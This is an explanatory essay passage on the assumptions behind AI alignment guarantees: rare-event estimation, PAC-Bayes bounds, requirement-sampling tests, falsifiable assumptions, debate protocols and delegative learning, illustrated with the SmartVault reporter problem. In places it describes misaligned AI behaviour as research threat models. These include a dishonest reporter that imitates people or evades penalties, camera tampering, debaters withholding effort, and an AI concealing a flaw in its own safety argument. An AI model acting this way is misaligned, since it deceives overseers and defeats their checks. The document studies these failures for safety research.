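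A model can also fail by chance on a prompt it usually handles well, because it picks its words partly at random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate this risk for a fixed prompt. They change the weights of a copy of the model until the event becomes common, sample from the copy, and correct for the change as in importance sampling. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the events easiest to verify, with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used to train the copy.

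The estimates are still rough. For GPT-2 and events this rare, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. The copy may also learn only the easiest ways to produce the event. The samples then contain few or no examples of the other ways, so the estimate is usually too low, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

Yang and colleagues could check their method because they had independent estimates of the true probabilities. Below about one in a billion, such checks are no longer possible, and users have to assume that the methods keep working. They may also have to make assumptions about the inputs. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt has three unusual features at once. In 10,000 real prompts, each feature appears twice, and no prompt has all three. If the features are independent, the chance of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But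 the absence of failures in the sample by itself supports only an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is nearly 40 million times higher. No analysis of the model can show whether the features are independent, because that depends on the people who write the prompts.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and bad priors

Bayesian guarantees usually require realizability, which means that the prior gives the true world some weight. If it doesn't, the user can't tell from the guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this problem. They hold for any prior chosen before seeing the data, and a bad prior only makes the bound weaker.

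A simple case shows why. Suppose training picks a hypothesis h that makes no errors on n examples, and h had prior weight P(h). A hypothesis with error rate e gets through n examples with probability at most e to the power −en, if we write e in the base for Euler's number. Choose the error rate so that this probability equals δP(h). Since the prior weights add up to 1, the chance that any hypothesis with a higher error rate than its own limit gets through is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

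error rate of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If h was the only hypothesis anyone considered, the first term is zero, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is 3/n again. The first term loosens the bound to account for using the data to choose h. It is small if the prior gave h a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

The general bound allows for errors in training and for a learner that ends up with a distribution Q over hypotheses (the posterior) instead of a single one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

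error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If Q is a single hypothesis, the divergence is just ln(1/P(h)). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root comes to:

| Divergence (nats) | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
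| 0 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.16 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 1.58 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last bound is vacuous (it rules nothing out). Anyone who can calculate the divergence can therefore see, before relying on the system, that the prior was too poor for the amount of data. The prior may still be usable with more data, since a divergence of 50,000 nats would add only 0.16 to the bound with a million examples.

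The bound does not show whether the data distribution has changed. For SmartVault's human simulator, the bound could be small and correct for the easy scenarios used in training, and it would be the same number if next month's questions were all about tampering.

### Testing on new requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes Aligned-PAC, a framework that includes some of this change in the test. Developers sample the requirements that the system should meet as well as examples, whereas in ordinary learning theory they sample only examples of a single task. Each requirement consists of a way to score behaviour, a distribution of situations, and the highest acceptable average loss.

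A self-driving car might have separate requirements to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads, to avoid collisions in a set of dangerous situations, and to stop fully at stop signs, which many people don't do. The dangerous situations get their own requirement, however rare they are on the road. The car gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, so very smooth driving can't compensate for collisions.

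Developers train the system on some requirements and then test it on new ones from the same source. A requirement's score is zero if the system meets it, and otherwise the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the limit. Losses and limits lie between 0 and 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average score over all the requirements the source could produce, minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means that success in training was misleading.

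Their first theorem gives the number of tests needed to estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers draw N fresh requirements and also make N random picks from the training requirements. They then test the system on k new examples for each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 8 × 4.382 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506 fresh requirements, with 10 examples each. The training requirements need the same number of examples, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120.

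The random choice of requirements can shift each average by up to 0.025, and judging each requirement on only ten examples can add up to another 0.025. The error is therefore up to 0.05 for each average and up to 0.1 for the difference between them. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the total to 560,920 examples, eight times as many. With a more efficient design that combines many quick assessments with a few careful ones, the total grows about fourfold instead, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

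An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse, because a system that failed one requirement in ten as badly as possible would have an average score of 0.1. Another of their theorems is better suited to high standards. A system that violates more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing tests on 600 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. This is close to the 3/n rule, with 6 in place of 3 because a test on 35 examples may catch such a violation only half the time.

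These results are attractive because they require no theory of how the system learned, but the system must stay fixed during the evaluation. If developers use the evaluation to improve the system, they need either fresh requirements or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

The theorems don't establish whether the sampled requirements represent what people want. Thousands of near-duplicates could leave out something essential, and the source of the requirements also determines how much each one counts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. If the source never produces a requirement about tampering with cameras, a million requirements from it won't reveal whether the system tampers with them. A reward-seeking model may also treat each new requirement as another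 grader to please.

Moving the problem to the source of the requirements is still useful, because people can read the requirements, complain about missing ones and add them, which is much easier than examining a network's motives. But they can't learn from reading the requirements how many a system must be trained on before it does well on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open in general, and note that even for ordinary learning, the available bounds are often too loose to explain why modern networks generalise.

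### Falsifiable assumptions and measurable quantities

In 2003, the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed classifying cryptographic assumptions by how easily they could be shown to be false. Roughly, an assumption is falsifiable if there is a challenge that someone could solve if the assumption were false, and whose solution can be checked efficiently. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable because anyone can publish the product of two large random primes, and a person who finds the primes can prove it by multiplying them.

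Some cryptographic protocols instead assume that anyone who can produce a certain kind of number must know a secret behind it. To refute this, someone would have to show that a program produces such a number without knowing the secret, and there is no simple way to check what a program doesn't know. The assumption that SmartVault's reporter says what the AI knows is hard to test for much the same reason.

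A falsifiable assumption can still be refuted too late. Some hardness assumptions stood for years before AI systems refuted them in 2026. A public challenge also works only if whoever can win it comes forward. A cryptographer who can factor large numbers might want the fame, but a misaligned AI that found a flaw in its own safety argument would have a reason to keep quiet. For alignment, people therefore need a test they can run themselves, or with help from systems they already trust.

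In *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that he would be thrilled if an alignment method ended up depending on "clearly defined and measurable quantities" that researchers could track as models grow. For example, theory might show that a safe method costs more than an unsafe one by some bounded factor, but not whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. On a training run that costs $100 million, a factor of 1.01 adds $1 million and a factor of 101 adds $10 billion. Developers would have to measure the factor on models of several sizes and see how it changes.

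Researchers can also test whether models can do a task the method relies on, such as modelling certain aspects of human preferences. Christiano considers this unusually easy to establish, because if a 2021 model can do the task, later models probably can too. But the fact that today's model has never deceived its testers is weak evidence about a more capable one, which may have more to gain from deception and be better at it. A safety argument is therefore more reliable if it depends on models' capabilities rather than on the absence of bad behaviour so far.

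### What each position allows people to test

The four kinds of guarantee differ in which of their assumptions people could test today, which they could test only on more capable systems or once systems are in use, and which testing could not establish.

| Range of the guarantee | Now | Only later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds that a prior favours | Whether the prior suits existing data | Whether it gave enough weight to hazards that then appear | That the true world has positive weight |
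| Models that a training process produces | Estimates of behaviour, against direct counts; fault rates over many small training runs | Whether both hold for the largest models | That estimates are right for events too rare to count |
| Adversaries of limited power | Judges' errors on questions with known answers | Whether stronger systems learn to debate well | That no better attack exists, unless someone proves it |
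| Cases with a plausible failure story | Individual steps in a story; the method's extra cost | Whether the measurements hold for larger models | That people have thought of every kind of failure |

Testing a prior against data on everyday events quickly shows whether it predicts them badly, but not whether it gives too little weight to a hazard like the unopened valve, where a mistake matters more.

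Assumptions about a training process seem to me the most testable of the four, although the 3/n rule severely limits testing here too. The δ in such a guarantee is a probability over training runs, so supporting δ ≤ 1% by counting takes about 300 runs without a fault. Researchers can do this with tiny networks, but developers won't train their largest model 300 times. They would have to extrapolate from small models or use estimates from the weights, as ARC hopes to do under its matching sampling principle. Researchers can at least check such estimates against direct counts for common events and find many mistakes before deployment. Christiano describes ARC's programme as a "specific and falsifiable" bet, and if it fails in the laboratory, researchers will have lost only some time.

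For an adversarial guarantee, people can measure how often judges are wrong on questions with known answers. But debate is meant for questions without known answers, where the error rate could be much higher. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by hiding known answers from the judges and asking progressively harder questions, but this only works up to the hardest questions somebody can answer reliably.

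The claim that nobody can tell a plausible failure story about a method is the easiest to challenge, because one good story refutes it and nobody has to build the AI first. ARC's prizes for counterexamples and new strategies came close to a public challenge in Naor's sense, although someone still had to judge whether a story was plausible. If nobody wins such a challenge, that is evidence that the method is safe, but it isn't proof, no matter how long the challenge stays open.

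## Does the assumption already contain the conclusion?

Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, which introduced the classification of falsifiable assumptions, begins with a conversation between two cryptographers. Alice has invented a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who wrote a message. Bob asks what assumption it depends on. Alice answers that she assumes no one can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. That is roughly the definition of a secure signature scheme, so her answer gives Bob no new reason to trust the scheme.

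An alignment guarantee can also assume its own conclusion. A theorem that a model answers honestly if training has made it honest is plainly circular, but assuming "a safe adviser" or "a well-chosen prior" can amount to the same thing. Logic alone can't identify the problem, because the premises of every valid proof imply its conclusion. We also need to ask whether people can establish the premise without first establishing that the system is aligned. In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) complain that some newer assumptions in cryptography are hard to separate from the schemes that use them, and they want cryptographers to rely on assumptions that are independent of the scheme.

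### Three checks

Three questions help to expose a premise that is the alignment claim in other words:

1. Can people state it without words such as "honest" or "aligned"?
2. Could a misaligned system satisfy it?
3. How much of the guarantee survives if it is slightly false?

Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, given its own model of the world. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems with, but replacing a premise about honesty with one about that model doesn't make the premise easier to check, because developers can't read the model directly. The definition also assumes that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables, so it doesn't cover an AI that lacks a concept its developers use, such as "diamond".

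Buhl and colleagues consider scheming hard to define, so their debate safety case instead requires evidence that a debater isn't passing up rewards it could have earned. One test they suggest is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The test may not be reliable, but people can run it without agreeing on what scheming is.

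Asking whether a misaligned system could satisfy the premise often produces a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest reporter is specific to one predictor. It might check whether the diamond is there by comparing that predictor's 38th and 187th variables, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors and would be penalised. But a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty completely by memorising what its own predictor looks like, simulating a person when it recognises that predictor, and outputting gibberish otherwise. Memorising the predictor is easy if it is simple to describe.

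If a premise excludes every misaligned system only by definition, as "a model that never deceives" does, it restates the alignment claim. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this because its premises concern the judges and the structure of the argument. Those premises can all hold even when a debater is dishonest, and the theorem still bounds that debater's chance of winning with a wrong answer.

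### How accurate the premise has to be

Many guarantees assume that inputs come from a distribution P, when the real ones come from a slightly different distribution Q. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

η = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Failure is one of those events, so

Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + η.

Suppose a proof shows that a system fails once in a billion uses under P, and the developers know the real distribution to within one in a million. The real failure rate could then be about one in a million, a thousand times higher, if one input in a million came from someone who had found a way to trigger the failure. Over a million independent uses, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

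A one-in-a-billion guarantee therefore needs an assumption accurate to about one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, it takes about three billion clean samples to show that fewer than one input in a billion comes from some other source, even if testers recognise such inputs on sight. The testers could instead have run the system on those samples and counted the failures. Although the assumption is worded differently from the conclusion, establishing it by sampling takes as much work.

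Total variation gives the least favourable bound, because it counts every difference between P and Q, including those unrelated to failure. Assuming a limit on probability ratios gives a more favourable one. If no event is more than 100 times as probable under Q as under P, the failure rate is at most 100 times as high under Q, or one in ten million in this example. However, this assumption rules out anyone who can choose the exact input that triggers the failure, so it is a poor assumption for a system that people may attack.

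Other guarantees weaken only slightly when a premise is slightly false. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) distinguishes learning theorems that assume the learner's class contains a perfect hypothesis from "agnostic" ones, which compare the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. If the best hypothesis is wrong 1% of the time, the agnostic guarantee still holds, and the learner's error is about one percentage point higher than with a perfect hypothesis.

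At the other extreme, a tiny error can reverse the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that does as well as possible by the training objective in every situation, will simulate the evaluator. If an evaluator labels 10,000 answers and gets ten wrong, always because glare hides the pedestal, an honest reporter that sees through the glare agrees with 99.9% of the labels. A simulator agrees with all of them, so only the simulator is optimal. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, and a difference of 0.1% may not decide which reporter it produces. But a proof that honesty is optimal under perfect labels would not apply to these labels.

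### Four guarantees for two reporters

In SmartVault, the honest reporter (the direct translator) and the human simulator both fit the training data perfectly. For each kind of guarantee, one premise assumes that training produces the translator, while another is a separate claim that people could investigate.

| Range of the guarantee | Premise that assumes the answer | Premise people could investigate |
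|---|---|---|
| Worlds that a prior favours | The prior favours honest reporters | The translator has a shorter program than the simulator |
| Models that a training process produces | Training finds the honest reporter | On the training questions, translating takes less computation than simulating a person |
| Adversaries of limited power | Judges recognise tampering | Judges rarely err on the small questions that a debate ends with |
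| Cases with a plausible failure story | Human simulators are implausible | A stated feature of training gives simulators a higher loss |

If the human simulator's shortest program is 40 bits shorter than the translator's, a simplicity prior favours the simulator by about a trillion to one (2⁴⁰). Training data on which both reporters are right don't change those odds. Forty bits is only about five characters of text, and choosing a different programming language could easily change the difference by more than that and might reverse the preference. The choice of language hardly matters for a predictor's total loss over a long run, but here it could decide which reporter people get.

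Good evidence would overcome these odds quickly. Suppose each reporter's theory gives its own answer a 99% chance of matching the label. On a yes-or-no question where the reporters disagree, each correct label then multiplies the odds by 99 in the translator's favour, so seven such labels are enough to reverse odds of a trillion to one. But the reporters disagree when tampering has fooled people, and people who have been fooled can't supply correct labels.

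So someone has to show that the prior doesn't favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues first suggest that it may not, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a function for each concept people ask about. But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits, and the translator takes 400,000 plus 100,000 for each layer of abstraction between people's idea of a diamond and the predictor's. The translator is shorter with five layers (900,000 bits) but longer with seven (1.1 million). The premise could therefore hold for today's predictor but fail for the next one if its concepts are further from human ones.

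A training-process guarantee must show which reporter training finds. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising computation to favour the translator. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so a translator may be able to look up the answer, whereas a simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the video. This can fail if the training questions require only easy inferences, because simulating a person then takes a fixed amount of computation, while looking up answers takes more as the predictor grows, perhaps to 10¹³ variables. They still found this more hopeful than their earlier attempts, because a cleverly chosen set of questions might make simulation take enough computation for the penalty to favour the translator.

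*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats the gap between the two reporters as an empirical matter. Its method trains a language model under descriptions of oversight that range in quality, then tries to draw on what the model knows about an ideal evaluator. To support the premise that models have this knowledge, the paper cites evidence that they can often tell whether their own answers are right and that their internal activations contain information about what is true. The method also needs models to extrapolate from increasingly good evaluators to an ideal one. A model that had only learned to imitate the best evaluator in its training would look the same until people asked it something harder. Developers could test part of this extrapolation by leaving their strongest evaluator out of training and comparing its verdicts with the model's answers.

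An adversarial guarantee must show that a judge can catch the false reporter within the stated limits. Assuming that judges recognise tampering would beg the question, because the human simulator is dangerous only when they don't. A debate could end with small questions, such as whether a command writes to the camera's memory, and developers can measure how often judges get those wrong. But this works only if the argument breaks down into such questions, and an argument about an attack based on physics that nobody knows might not do so in the time available.

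The judges may also have to be very accurate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, with ρ = 4 and three levels, a debater with a wrong answer loses at least one debate in 64 if the judge is always right. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in a fraction e of debates, a dishonest debater may lose as few as 1/64 − e of her debates, and an honest one as many as e. Developers can be sure of telling them apart only if e is below 1/128, or about 0.8%.

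The failure-story standard assumes least about the two reporters. The human simulator doesn't contradict anything known about the world, so the standard rejects the method until someone gives a reason to exclude the simulator. Saying that it would be a strange thing for a network to learn is a weak reason. Showing that it has a higher loss on particular questions is better, because a breaker can then look for a dishonest reporter that avoids the higher loss. The standard can still become circular because it depends on what counts as "plausible", and anyone who already expects training to produce honesty will find the simulator implausible.

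### Assuming a policy that avoids traps

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is a case of suspected circularity. It defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. A regret bound rules out such growth, so an assumption about avoiding traps is already close to the conclusion.

In the discussion of her agenda, Kosoy considered restricting the theory to worlds in which some base policy, a fixed way of behaving, doesn't fall into traps. She pointed out that this restricts very little:

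1. Take any learnable class of worlds, which means that some algorithm has low regret in all of them.
2. That algorithm must mostly avoid traps in those worlds, or its regret would be high.
3. Let the algorithm itself be the base policy.
4. Every world in the class is now one in which the base policy avoids traps.

Any learnable class can therefore satisfy the assumption by definition, whatever worlds it contains. A theorem that agents can learn wherever a safe base policy exists might then be only a tautology, that agents can learn in learnable classes.

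Describing the world differently can make a trap disappear. In Kosoy's example of two actions and two worlds, no agent can have a regret bound on both worlds. We could instead describe a single world in which a fair coin decides which action is the good one. The agent still has a 50% chance of making an irreversible mistake, but this is no longer a trap, because even the best policy for that world does no better.

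Kosoy's proposed repair is to limit the base policy, perhaps by restricting its computational complexity. If the base policy may use only a million operations per decision, an algorithm that needs a billion can't serve as its own base policy. The theorem would then have to show that a simple safe policy is enough for a much more capable agent to learn safely, which is a substantial claim. People could also examine a simple policy more easily. Kosoy didn't prove such a theorem in the discussion.

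Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* how much a related limit matters. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They also assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action from a similar input adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

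If the mentor's policy can be anything that satisfies the assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs into small sections and sets the correct action in each one independently, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. With 10,000 sections between 0 and 1 and the constant set to 1, a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks only 100 times has to guess in nearly all the sections and is wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor is certain to avoid it.

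However, if the mentor's policy comes from a known class with a finite VC dimension and no small set of inputs is too probable, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but before taking an action, it asks for help if the input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with one-dimensional inputs give a regret of about 0.01, and the agent asks on 10% of steps. With ten-dimensional inputs, these rise to about 0.52 and 72%, so the guarantee would be very weak for anything like SmartVault. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds that their actions can change permanently.

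These theorems aren't circular, because the VC dimension of a class of policies can be finite whether or not the policies are safe. But the theorems compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

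Local generalization could also bring the circularity back. Plaut and colleagues require only that some representation exists in which the mentor's advice carries over between similar inputs. That is trivially true if the representation may include the mentor's own choice as a feature. To give the assumption content, developers have to specify the distance measure the agent will use. They then have to argue that safe and unsafe plans are far apart on that measure, even though a SmartVault plan that protects the diamond may differ by one command from a plan that tampers with the camera.

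A critic of Kosoy's agenda found another hidden premise in the assumption of a safe adviser. If an AI halfway through building a nuclear reactor hands control to an adviser who doesn't understand reactors, the adviser may do something disastrous, even if they are safe when acting alone. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, so that an AI that learns from the adviser also has to explain its plans before carrying them out. The critic thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. If so, the guarantee depends on people understanding the AI's plans.

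### Why conditional results can still help

One could object that all these results only move the problem somewhere else, as Kosoy does about her own use of advisers. Children learn about dangers from their parents, and evolution supplied some knowledge before that, but the chain has to end somewhere. It is unclear how humanity as a whole avoided traps. Moving the problem is still progress if that makes it easier to work on.

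In learning theory, for example, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Sterkenburg explains. Assuming one therefore amounts to assuming the other. But the VC dimension can be easier to check, because it depends only on which combinations of answers the rules can give, while establishing learnability directly requires considering every possible distribution of the data. Rules of the form "yes to every number above t", for instance, have VC dimension 1, because a single number can get either answer and no rule says yes to one number and no to a larger one.

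Naor offers a similar criterion for cryptography. A security proof is interesting if it derives a claim that is hard to refute from an assumption that would be easy to refute if it were false. Alice's proof fails this test because her assumption is no easier to refute than the security of her scheme. A debate theorem does better because developers can test whether judges make too many errors on small questions with known answers, even though nobody can directly check a report about tampering that people can't detect.

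Buhl and colleagues defend their unfinished safety case by arguing that writing it out shows which missing evidence matters most. Writing it out also divides the work, since people who study judges' errors don't need to know how to stop a debater from withholding good strategies.

People may repeat the conclusion and forget the condition. According to *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, a note from the Weizmann Institute, cryptographers should write "We have primitive P, assuming A" instead of "We have primitive P" (a primitive is a basic cryptographic tool), and theorems should state the assumption even when it is obvious to every reader. An alignment researcher who follows this rule would write that debate exposes wrong answers, assuming that judges err in fewer than 0.8% of debates and that the arguments break down into questions the judges can answer. Readers could then dispute either condition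 without deciding whether the AI is honest.
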